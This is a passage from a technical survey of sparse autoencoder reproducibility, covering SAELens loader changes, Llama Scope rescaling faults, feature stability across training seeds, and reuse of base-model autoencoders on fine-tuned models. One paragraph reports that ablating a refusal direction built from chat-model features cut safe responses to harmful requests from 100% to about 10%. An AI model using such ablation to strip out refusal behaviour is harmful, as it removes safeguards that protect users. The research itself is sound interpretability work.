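The new default may well be better, but it produces a different SAE. A script from early 2025 probably won't run unchanged on version 6, because the settings have moved into a nested structure. Whoever ports it will copy every setting it specifies, but if it doesn't specify a bandwidth, the new run will use 0.05 instead of the original 0.001, with the same data, seed and stated hyperparameters. Someone who then finds fewer matching features than expected could easily blame the random seed or the original paper. The examples in the SAELens manual use bandwidths of 0.01 and 2.0 for two versions of the sparsity loss, so a reader could not guess the value.

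The loader changed again in version 6.12.3, from 26 September 2025, which SAELens' *Releases* (2025) describes as a fix to "properly convert old SAELens TopK SAEs on load". An older TopK SAE could therefore behave differently before and after this release, even though its file was the same. The entry doesn't give the size of the error or list the releases affected. Two weeks later, version 6.14.0 began rescaling the decoder of TopK SAEs during training, and version 6.14.2 changed the default behaviour of the evaluation function, `run_evals()`. If a paper gives its SAELens version only as "6", readers can't tell which of these changes applied.

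### The Llama Scope loading problem

Different SAE releases require different rescaling of activations. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, ran 27 public SAEs on eight models, following each release's preprocessing. The SAEs for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 4B needed no rescaling. The Mistral SAEs needed every token's activation scaled to the same length. Those from Llama Scope, a collection for Llama-3.1-8B, needed activations scaled by a fixed factor computed from a dataset.

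*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaling problem with Llama Scope's SAEs. They use JumpReLU, and each feature's threshold applies to the rescaled activation. Calling the `encode` function in SAELens directly skipped the rescaling, unless the user had first folded the factor into the SAE's weights. The average length of the raw activations was 12.1 at layer 16 and 31.6 at layer 25. If the SAE expects an average length of 64, a common choice because it is the square root of the model's 4,096 dimensions, the missing factor at layer 16 is about 5.3. A feature with a threshold of 3 and no bias, whose encoder gives 1 on the raw activation, should then reach 5.3 and be active, but without the rescaling it stays at 1 and is inactive.

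The decoder had a more obvious fault. Its reconstruction error was about 10,000 times the variance of the activations. An SAE that always returned the average activation would score 1 on this measure, and Llama Scope reports explaining about 90% of the variance, which corresponds to a score of 0.1. A missing factor of 5.3 doesn't easily account for the error, because a reconstruction 5.3 times too large would typically score in the tens. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to an inconsistency in the loader but don't locate it.

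They dropped every reconstruction figure for Llama Scope and used only its encoder. They also ran the affected analysis twice, with and without the rescaling. That analysis tracks Llama-3.1-8B through Tulu 3, a public series of checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), preference training and reinforcement learning. For each checkpoint, they listed the 10,000 strongest pairs of features active together at layers 16 and 25. They then measured the overlap between the lists of successive checkpoints, where 1 means the lists are identical.

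The overlap between the base model and the fine-tuned one was 0.669 without the rescaling and 0.697 with it. For the later stages, the overlaps in the two runs agreed to within 0.001, for example 0.796 for the step from fine-tuning to preference training. Fine-tuning still changed the lists most, so the paper's conclusion about the order of the stages held. The team also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B themselves in a separate experiment, which used the rescaled version, so its result doesn't depend on the faulty call.

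Absolute values were less reliable. Chen and colleagues also measured how unevenly the pairs' total weight is spread over features, using the Gini coefficient, for which 0 means perfectly even. For the base model it was 0.780 without the rescaling and 0.815 with it. No training stage changed it by more than 0.009 in the first run or 0.019 in the second. The loader setting therefore had a bigger effect than any training stage, and comparing one paper's raw figure with another's rescaled one could suggest a training effect that doesn't exist.

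A control on another model, Qwen3-1.7B, explains why the main conclusion held up. The team replaced the SAE's encoder with random directions and still detected the change from fine-tuning. A method that works with random directions will usually also work with a badly scaled SAE, but bad scaling can still invalidate a claim about what one particular feature represents.

The rescaled run may not have been fully correct either. Chen and colleagues measured an L0 of about 1,500 in that run, out of roughly 131,000 features, and treat this as a sign that Llama Scope is denser than other collections. Mei and Ma list a measured L0 of 50 for three Llama Scope SAEs at layers 8, 16 and 24. Their SAEs have about 33,000 features each, and the two teams used different text, but neither difference seems enough to explain a thirtyfold gap in L0. This gap and the decoder's error together suggest that some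 other part of the loading was still wrong.

The same paper has a smaller example involving TransformerLens-style weight processing. In a pilot experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, the team disturbed a set of SAE features and compared the effect on the model's output with that of disturbing random features. They later found four defects, one of which was that the pilot had loaded the model with weight processing while the code that selected the features had not. After the corrections, the effect of the chosen features changed little, from 0.550 to 0.581, but that of the random features rose from 0.008 to 0.027, so the ratio between the two fell to about a third of its earlier value. Chen and colleagues didn't measure the effect of the loading mismatch separately, but it was probably small. Qwen3 uses RMSNorm, so folding would not have changed the residual stream, and centring, if the loader had applied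 it, would have damaged the model's predictions.

### Checks that catch loading faults

Comparing a newly loaded model's predictions with those of the Hugging Face original reveals damaged or mismatched weights. The comparison should use probabilities, since centring the unembedding shifts the logits. It can't detect whether GPT-2's residual stream has been centred, because centring preserves the predictions by design. To check for centring, a researcher can average the 768 entries of the activation at the hook point. If the average is zero up to rounding on every token, the stream is centred.

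Next come the SAE's published statistics. The table in *Browse these SAE Features on Neuronpedia* gives these values for some of Bloom's SAEs:

| Layer | L0 | Variance explained | Spliced loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43.61 | 94.90% | 3.45 |
| 7 | 57.29 | 93.08% | 3.45 |
| 8 | 65.47 | 92.57% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 71.10 | 92.05% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 53.79 | 91.12% | 3.52 |

No single column is enough to show that an SAE was loaded correctly. The spliced loss is identical for four of these layers, so it wouldn't reveal that someone had loaded the SAE and hook point for layer 7 instead of layer 8. It also misses any error in the mean of the reconstruction, because LayerNorm removes the mean. L0 differs between the layers, and in an SAE with thresholds it changes sharply if the scale factor is missing. But in a TopK SAE, L0 equals k for any input, so a correct L0 is no evidence of correct loading. The reconstruction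 error, which revealed the problem with Llama Scope, is the most general of these checks because it depends on the encoder, decoder, biases and scale.

Small discrepancies are normal, because people measure these statistics on different text. Passage length later caused a dispute about these same GPT-2 SAEs. An L0 of 62 where the table has 65 is probably due to sampling or a slightly different dataset, but an L0 of 20 or 1,500 should be presumed a loading fault. Averages can also hide a problem with individual features, so a claim about feature 18262 should be tested separately by running the SAE on a few of the example texts that Neuronpedia displays for that feature and comparing the activation values token by token.

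When a number is wrong, loading the model in three ways can narrow down the cause. TransformerLens's tests do this for GPT-2, using the new loader alone, compatibility mode without weight processing, and full processing. If the first two disagree at the same hook point, the fault is in the hooks or the forward pass. If only the third differs, the cause is weight processing. If all three agree and the SAE's statistics are still wrong, the next place to look is the code that loads the SAE.

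## Does a retrained sparse autoencoder find the same features?

A correct loader recovers the features of one SAE. But developers also replace SAEs, for example after fixing a bug in the training code, and people replicating a finding often use an SAE that somebody else trained. Even with the same model, data and recipe, an SAE trained from a new seed usually contains only some of the old features, under different index numbers. How many reappear depends on the SAE's size, type and training time, and also considerably on how the researcher counts them.

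### Matching features without their numbers

Training starts from random weights, and reordering the features doesn't change the loss. If the weights at one index happen to start near a useful direction, they will often end up learning it, so a feature's index depends mostly on the random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026; first appeared in 2025) gives an example from two SAEs that differ only in their seed. Feature 1817 of one and feature 66 of the other both respond to adverbs of frequency, such as "often", and their directions are almost identical.

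Researchers therefore match features by direction, usually with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Unrelated directions score close to 0 when there are many dimensions. In the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M's residual stream, for example, two random directions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.035.

Suppose two SAEs, A and B, have three features each, with these cosine similarities:

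| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The simplest method matches each feature of A to its nearest neighbour in B. The average similarity is then (0.95 + 0.60 + 0.65) / 3 = 0.73, but A2 and A3 are both matched to B2, and B3 has no partner. One-to-one matching prevents this. Pairing the features in order gives an average of 0.65. Swapping the last two partners lowers A2's similarity by 0.05 and raises A3's by 0.25, so the best matching is A1–B1, A2–B3 and A3–B2, with an average of (0.95 + 0.55 + 0.65) / 3 = 0.72. Three features have only six possible matchings, but for thousands of features researchers use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best matching without trying them all.

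Many studies count two features as the same only if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. By that rule, only A1–B1 matches, so one feature in three is shared even though the average similarity is 0.72. With a threshold of 0.6, two would be shared, and with 0.5, all three.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report the average, which they call the mean correlation coefficient:

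MCC(A, B) = (1/n) max_M Σ_(i,j)∈M |a_i · b_j| / (‖a_i‖ ‖b_j‖)

Here a_i and b_j are decoder columns, M is a one-to-one matching, and n is the number of pairs in it. Dividing by the lengths removes differences in scale. The absolute value counts two opposite directions as a perfect match. This is odd for SAEs because their features can't have negative activations, but it probably matters little for close matches.

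The choice between nearest neighbours and one-to-one matching makes little difference for real SAEs. The threshold matters more. The usual value, a cosine similarity of 0.7, comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) added features from a larger GPT-2 SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, seemingly because they carried new information, while those above 0.7 tended to make it worse because the SAE then represented the same thing twice. The same team set the threshold at 0.4 for two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2. Later studies have used 0.7 for other models and architectures.

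Features that match in direction usually match in behaviour too. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of matched features token by token and found a median correlation of 0.90. The median correlation for the second-best candidate in the other SAE was 0.03 or less.

### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose trained their main SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They matched the encoder rows and the decoder columns separately, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two of these SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on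 Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Training more SAEs finds more of the missing features, but slowly. Among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict its activity with a score of 0.865. The feature it was matched with in another SAE, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A clear label is therefore poor evidence that a feature will reappear in a second SAE, and the feature's absence there is little reason to think it meaningless.

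In larger SAEs, a smaller share of features matches across seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of features matched in an SAE with 512 features, 87.0% in one with 4,096 and 54.5% in one with 32,768 (which also allowed twice as many active features per token). *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses an SAE with only fifteen features to classify steps of reasoning, and found an average match of 93.3% across five seeds. This suggests that the paper's taxonomy is stable, but not that an SAE a thousand times as large would be.

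### Which features are unstable?

Readers can't tell from an overall percentage whether the feature in a particular paper is stable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the stability of each feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64, and took one as the reference. A reference feature's reappearance rate is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a direction whose cosine similarity to the feature is at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if the rate was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

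The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features. They responded mostly to the surface of the text, such as punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Explanations of stable features were more often about phrases, grammatical roles or broader topics. GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the explanations.

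Removing unstable features from the reconstruction also did much less harm than removing stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones in separate tests, to make up for the unstable features' lower activity. Removing the unstable features still barely changed the reconstruction or the model's next-token loss.

One explanation for instability is that the SAEs find the same region of activation space but divide it differently. In a three-dimensional region, for example, one SAE might learn the three axes as its features, while another learns the directions (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). These directions are also at right angles to one another and span the same space, but no cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so the two SAEs share no features at the usual threshold.

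Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which they confined to a plane. TopK SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, while those in the plane had a reappearance rate of about 25%. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other SAEs. They present this as one mechanism, without claiming that it explains every unstable feature.

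The shared subspace in GPT-2 is large, however. By a measure called effective rank, the unstable features use 59–65% of the dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 in GPT-2 small. A random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size, so we learn little about what a feature represents from knowing that it lies in the shared subspace.

Most people who want to cite a feature have only one SAE and can't afford to train 95 more. Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run whether a feature is stable, meaning that it reappears with other seeds. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M from three seeds and gave a simple classifier six statistics for each feature, such as its activity and its contribution to the reconstruction. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the classifier ranked them correctly 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activity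 alone. The best single predictor was a feature's closeness to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Features with closer neighbours were more likely to reappear, which surprised the team, who had expected isolated features to be more stable.

When transferred to GPT-2 small, the same classifier ranked 77% of pairs correctly, but only after the team rescaled the statistics for the new model. Without rescaling, it did worse than chance. The classifier could be a quick first check on a cited feature, but Lim and colleagues tested it only on TopK SAEs, and Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs use ReLU.

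### Why the published figures disagree

Song and colleagues report a much more encouraging figure than Paulo and Belrose, an MCC of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. The two results come from the same model but don't contradict each other. MCC is an average, and in the worked example above it is 0.72 even though only a third of the features are shared. Song and colleagues also used an SAE half the size, trained it on a different part of the model, and chose the settings that gave the highest consistency in a sweep.

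Other gaps between results are harder to explain. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features were stable in their Pythia-70M SAEs with k = 64. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports that ordinary TopK SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model shared fewer than 2% of their features across three seeds.

| Study | Model | Features | What counts as a return | Result |
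|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Encoder and decoder agree, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Same | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 in 95% of other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 in both other runs | 64% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | Encoder and decoder agree, both cosines at least 0.7 | Under 2% |
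| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average decoder cosine | 0.80 |

The stricter test accounts for only part of the gap on Pythia-70M. Even when Jedryszek and Crook compared decoder directions alone, fewer than 10% of features passed. Their SAEs were twice as large, and the amount of training may also have differed. Among features that matched either everywhere or nowhere in Lim and colleagues' runs, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. Stability also depends on the number of active features, k. Lim and colleagues' SAEs with k = 256 had almost no stable features (3.4%), and both Gerasimov and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose found that stability fell as k rose. A percentage from one paper is therefore a poor guide to any SAE with other settings.

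Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty learn more similar features across seeds than TopK SAEs do, even at the same L0. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2. Their ReLU SAE with an L0 of 62 had 81.0% stable and 0.3% unstable features, compared with 52.2% and 9.8% for the TopK SAE with k = 64. However, the ReLU SAE's reconstruction was worse, explaining 83.3% of the variance compared with 89.2% for the TopK SAE. A JumpReLU SAE fell between them on both measures, with 3.4% unstable features and 88.4% of the variance explained.

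A later version of *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse, with TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent of seven architectures on Pythia-160M. Features that are almost never active may explain the conflict. They get little training signal and end up in arbitrary places, which lowers the average consistency, and the paper's standard ReLU SAE had many of them. If this is right, the ranking depends on how well each team's training recipe keeps features active and on whether the team counts the dead ones. Nobody seems to have settled the matter by running both recipes under the same test.

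### Training data and the illusion of convergence

Longer training reduces the share of unstable features, up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, that share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at much smaller amounts. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens' worth of activations and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's strict test. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

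| Training tokens | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

By 25 to 50 million tokens, the SAEs' effect on the model's predictions was close to the reference, but well over half of the features were not. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes an even wider gap. With little training data, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between two seeds' decoders is within 1.5% of what random directions would give. A developer who stops training when the loss levels off may therefore release an SAE whose individual features would not reappear in another training run.

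Ghosh and colleagues' figures may overstate how well features survive retraining, because their runs appear to share starting weights. In two of the three example pairs they print from the ReLU SAEs, the feature has the same index in both SAEs (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). With at least 16,384 features in each SAE, that would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. Feature 1507 responds to comparatives such as "more … than" in both SAEs. But feature 2782 responds to the word "average" and nearby mathematics in the small run, and to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code in the reference. Someone who looked up 2782 in the new SAE, expecting the old feature, would find a plausible but wrong one.

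### Stability that comes from the starting point

At least one report of more stable SAEs is in doubt because the runs it compared shared starting weights. An archetypal SAE restricts each decoder column to a weighted average of reference points, which are found by clustering the activations. Its inventors reported that separate runs agreed much better than those of ordinary SAEs. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that every run started from the same reference points, so the decoders were identical before training began. They may have agreed after training only because they had changed little.

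Brzozowski and Chung tested this on Pythia-160M by giving the archetypal SAEs random starts but keeping the restriction. They measured the average cosine distance (one minus the similarity) from each feature to its nearest counterpart in the other run. This distance began at about 0.88 and fell to 0.35 after 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts reached 0.17, so the restriction slowed convergence.

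They also ran the reverse test, giving an ordinary TopK SAE the shared starting points without the restriction. The distances here use one-to-one matching on Pythia-160M, and lower means more alike:

| SAE | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The shared starting decoder accounts for all of the apparent advantage, and the restriction made both numbers worse. The experiment covers one layer of one language model and a small set of rabbit images, with no search over settings, so archetypal SAEs might still do better elsewhere. The objection to the original comparison holds either way, because two runs that start with the same decoder can't show that training from different decoders produces the same features.

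Cosine similarity can also inflate agreement by itself. If the average activation over a dataset is far from zero, directions built from raw activations all lean towards it, much as the stars of a distant galaxy all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth. The reference points for Pythia-160M had an average cosine of 0.36 to one another before Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the dataset's average, and 0.002 afterwards. (This is not the centring that TransformerLens applies, which works within each activation.)

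The same problem can affect comparisons between released SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose concluded that another group's success in matching Gemma Scope features across layers probably depended on the shared seed.

Most studies of seeds, including those by Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues, varied the starting weights but fed every run the same data in the same order. Another laboratory that retrained an SAE would probably change both the starting weights and the data order, and might use different text as well, so its features would probably overlap less with the original ones than these studies suggest.

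### Ways to train more stable SAEs

Weight regularisation adds a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights to the training loss. When Jedryszek and Crook used it on Pythia-70M, the share of live features that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. The success rate of steering with single features also rose, from 6.3% to 13.0%. A language model judged success by whether the text moved towards the feature's concept.

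Both gains are smaller than they first appear. The penalty killed about 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in the SAE used for steering, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. The 13.0% covers only features for which the language model could write a valid explanation, which were 185 of the 300 sampled, compared with all 300 from the ordinary SAE. If the other 115 had all failed at steering, the rate would have been 8.0%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having fewer features, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 would learn similar ones, but they didn't train one to test this.

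Gerasimov and colleagues built a stable SAE from several unstable ones. They pooled the features from different seeds, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and trained the result briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. The drawback is having to train the source SAEs first, although a modest number seems to be enough.

Other proposals change how a single SAE is trained. Brzozowski and Chung, in separate papers, tie each encoder row more closely to its decoder column and report gains in stability and reconstruction. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports similar gains from iSAE, a modified TopK SAE. None of these methods preserves the old indices, so someone still has to search for an old feature and publish the result, but the search is more likely to succeed when the SAE is more stable.

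### Should consistency be a requirement?

In 2025, Song and colleagues argued that consistency between runs should become an essential criterion for judging SAEs. If features change from run to run, other groups can't replicate the circuits built from them, and researchers have to label the features of every new SAE from scratch. Consistency is especially important when a company trains an SAE on private data and publishes only the features and their explanations, because outsiders then have no other way to check that a feature isn't a quirk of one run. Song and colleagues also observed that researchers already treat features as well defined when they use techniques such as steering and ablation.

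Gerasimov and colleagues give another reason for such a requirement. They trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The automatic explanations of the SAEs' features could still score highly, but hardly any of the features were stable. A consistency check would have revealed this failure, which could not be seen from the labels.

Paulo and Belrose instead take instability as a reason to regard an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features the model really uses. Leask and colleagues reach a similar view by comparing SAEs of different sizes. They found that a feature for "Einstein" in a large SAE breaks down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. In a simpler illustration, a small SAE might represent three colours and three shapes with six features, one for each colour and each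 shape. A large one might use nine, one for each combination, so that each object activates one feature instead of two. Neither is a mistake, so Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size that suits the task.

The disagreement depends on whether there is a single correct dictionary for SAEs trained from different seeds to converge on. Song and colleagues cite a theorem that two dictionaries must agree up to order and scale if both reproduce the data exactly with k active features per example, and no two different sets of k-sparse activations give the same output. But real SAEs don't reproduce their data exactly. The theorem also assumes a special set of examples. In the version Song and colleagues use, the size of this set is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features, which is about 10^363 for 16,384 features and k = 64. They accept that their results on language models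 are evidence of approximate consistency and not a guarantee.

Ghosh and colleagues prove a related result as the amount of data grows. They also have to assume that the best possible SAE is unique apart from feature order. The plateau at 8% suggests that this assumption fails for at least some features, although imperfect optimisation could also cause a plateau.

The two sides disagree less about practice than about theory. By 2026, Song and colleagues had softened their demand. They recommend routinely reporting stability across seeds for new architectures, benchmarks and SAEs meant for reuse. For a single applied study, they accept that the money may be better spent on other things, but ask that the missing check "be treated as a limitation". Barez and colleagues also recommend reporting stability across seeds, alongside reconstruction loss.

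A successful steering experiment shows that a direction is useful, whether or not another seed would find it. Requiring only a minimum similarity score between runs would be a bad rule, because a developer could meet it by fixing the starting weights or training a tiny SAE. The report would also need to state what varied between the runs, how features were matched, how dead features were treated and what random directions scored. Even then, a high score could hide unstable rare features. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, average similarity was 0.96 for the most active features and 0.51 for the least active. They warn that researchers could then ignore some of the less stable features, including those for minority groups or rarely used languages.

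### Which claims survive retraining

Applying a claim about a numbered feature to a retrained SAE requires finding the feature's counterpart, checking that it is active on the same tokens and repeating any intervention. Whether a counterpart exists depends on the feature. Feature 18262 in Bloom's layer-8 SAE is active on 0.332% of tokens, which is between Gerasimov and colleagues' averages for unstable and stable features. It belongs to a ReLU SAE, which is associated with stability in their data, but it promotes tokens that begin with one particular letter, and a connection to spelling is more typical of unstable features.

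**Subspaces.** A claim that some behaviour depends on a group of directions can hold even if every feature changes, as in the three-dimensional example. If it does, the new SAE's features should span nearly the same subspace, and removing that subspace should have the same effect. The smaller the subspace, the stronger this evidence is. Researchers making this kind of claim should save the directions, not just the feature numbers.

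Of the aggregate statistics, reconstruction quality usually changes least when an SAE is retrained. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, it stayed close to the reference even when few features matched. Scores for finding a known concept with a single feature were also broadly stable, but scores for unlearning, which suppresses features to remove a model's knowledge of a topic, varied widely with the amount of data, the architecture and the sparsity. If a paper reports only how much variance its SAE explains, a retrained SAE should come close to that number, even if it has none of the features shown in the paper's figures.

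## Does a finding survive when the model underneath is retrained?

Sometimes the language model changes while the SAE stays the same. A developer fine-tunes a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chat model, and may later replace the chat model with a newer one. Feature 500 is still the same direction in the SAE, but the SAE's input activations now come from a model with different weights.

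### Using a base model's SAE on its fine-tuned versions

Few groups have the compute to train a new set of SAEs for every fine-tuned model. Reusing the base model's SAE avoids that training and keeps the feature numbers the same, so nobody has to match features between two SAEs. Reuse should work because fine-tuning usually changes the base weights only a little, so the residual stream should keep roughly the same directions. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model retrained from scratch, as Pythia was in 2023.

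*SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a base model also work on its chat version, using three pairs of models. On text from the Pile, the chat version of Mistral-7B had a loss of 1.70. The loss rose to 1.80 with the base model's SAE spliced in, and to 1.78 with an SAE trained on the chat model itself. The base SAE compared less well on other measures. It had 126 active features per token, against 101 for the chat SAE, and explained 60.9% of the variance, against 69.2%.

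A small Qwen model gave similar results, but transfer failed on the first Gemma 2B, whose chat version had moved unusually far from the base weights. The SAEs also failed on tokens with extremely large activations, mostly start-of-text markers and newlines. These made up less than 1% of tokens but caused errors elsewhere, so the Mistral figures above exclude them. The base SAE was originally trained on 800 million tokens, and training it on another 5 million tokens of chat-model activations fixed the problem. This produces a new SAE whose features start with the old numbers, but Kissane and colleagues did not check whether each feature kept its meaning.

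The gap between loss and explained variance also appeared on Gemma 2 9B, and *Gemma Scope* (2024) offers an explanation. Fine-tuning may mostly strengthen or weaken existing features and add a few chat-specific ones. If the new features have little effect on the next token, an SAE that lacks them will reconstruct activations worse without raising the loss much. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer* examined models fine-tuned for coding and mathematics, and found that an SAE's success was closely related to how similar the base and fine-tuned models' activations were.

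The text matters as well as the model. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models at three depths. Switching from web text to chat text, with the model unchanged, raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added only another 2–3%. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* gives a clearer example using a chat model's "refusal direction", which separates its activations on harmful and harmless requests. A base-model SAE trained on chat text reconstructed this direction better than a chat-model SAE trained on the Pile.

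An average score can hide a failure in the particular direction or layer that a finding depends on. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the base and chat versions of Gemma gave similar losses, but the base SAE's version of the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the original, compared with 0.98 for the chat SAE. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a language model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. SAEs trained on the base model worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as newly trained SAEs did, except at the deepest layer.

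### When the number stays and the behaviour changes

An autoencoder can reconstruct a retrained model's activations well even when different features are active. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared it with the original on the same text. The raw activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. The feature activations changed much more, and their similarity fell to 0.557 for one task at layer 22.

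Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 are 16 degrees apart, and the difference between them is about 28% of their length. An SAE's thresholds can magnify a change of that size, because a barely active feature can switch off completely. This could help explain the contrast. Chopra also reports only one run per task, so it is unclear how much of the drop would recur in a second run.

Galichin and colleagues found that, on the 13–17% of tokens where the base and chat activations differed most, between 10% and 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. Since their SAEs allow 100 active features per token, that means roughly 18 to 67 shared features per token. They also listed the 64 features of Gemma 2 2B most associated with harmful requests, once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's. Only five features were on both lists. Removing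 a direction built from the chat list cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base list only cut it to about 70%. Someone who identified refusal features in the base model and cited them for the chat model would therefore have cited mostly the wrong features.

Some features keep their role after retraining. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) follows feature 5441 of a layer-19 Gemma Scope SAE, which predicts when the model's code will be wrong. The feature's F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, was 0.821 in the base model and 0.772 in the chat model. Steering towards correct code fixed 4.04% of failures in the base model and 2.93% in the chat model, where the effect was still statistically significant. In *SAEPO* (2026), 94.3–97.1% of the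 1,000 most frequently active features of Qwen3-1.7B-Base were still among the top 1,000 after reinforcement learning, but this comparison does not cover rare features.

A base model's SAE may also have no direction for something the model learned later. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore trained one SAE on activations pooled from a starting model and all its reinforcement-learning checkpoints. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, most of the change was in about ten features near the output, many of them for formatting. Pooling works well for a finished series of checkpoints, but if the developer releases another checkpoint, researchers must either use an SAE that wasn't trained on its activations or train a new SAE and lose the existing feature numbering.

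### Measuring a change against reruns

Chen and colleagues, who encountered the Llama Scope loading problem in their work on Tulu 3, used Qwen3-1.7B to measure how much of the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version reappears when the fine-tuning is repeated. Comparing the base model with a single fine-tuned checkpoint doesn't show this.

They ran each version of the model on the same 500 prompts from the Pile and took the activations at the last token. SAEs trained on the base model turned these into features at layers 14 and 22. Each SAE keeps 50 features active, so one prompt gives up to 2,500 pairs made of a feature from each layer. The weight of a pair is

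w_ij = average over prompts of z_i × z_j

where z_i and z_j are the two features' activations, and only the 2,000 largest products on each prompt count. The 10,000 pairs with the largest weights form the model's co-activation graph. For two models with lists of pairs A and B, the displacement is

D = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The fraction is the Jaccard overlap, the number of pairs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If x of the 10,000 pairs are replaced, the displacement is D = 2x / (10,000 + x), so replacing 200 pairs gives a displacement of 0.039.

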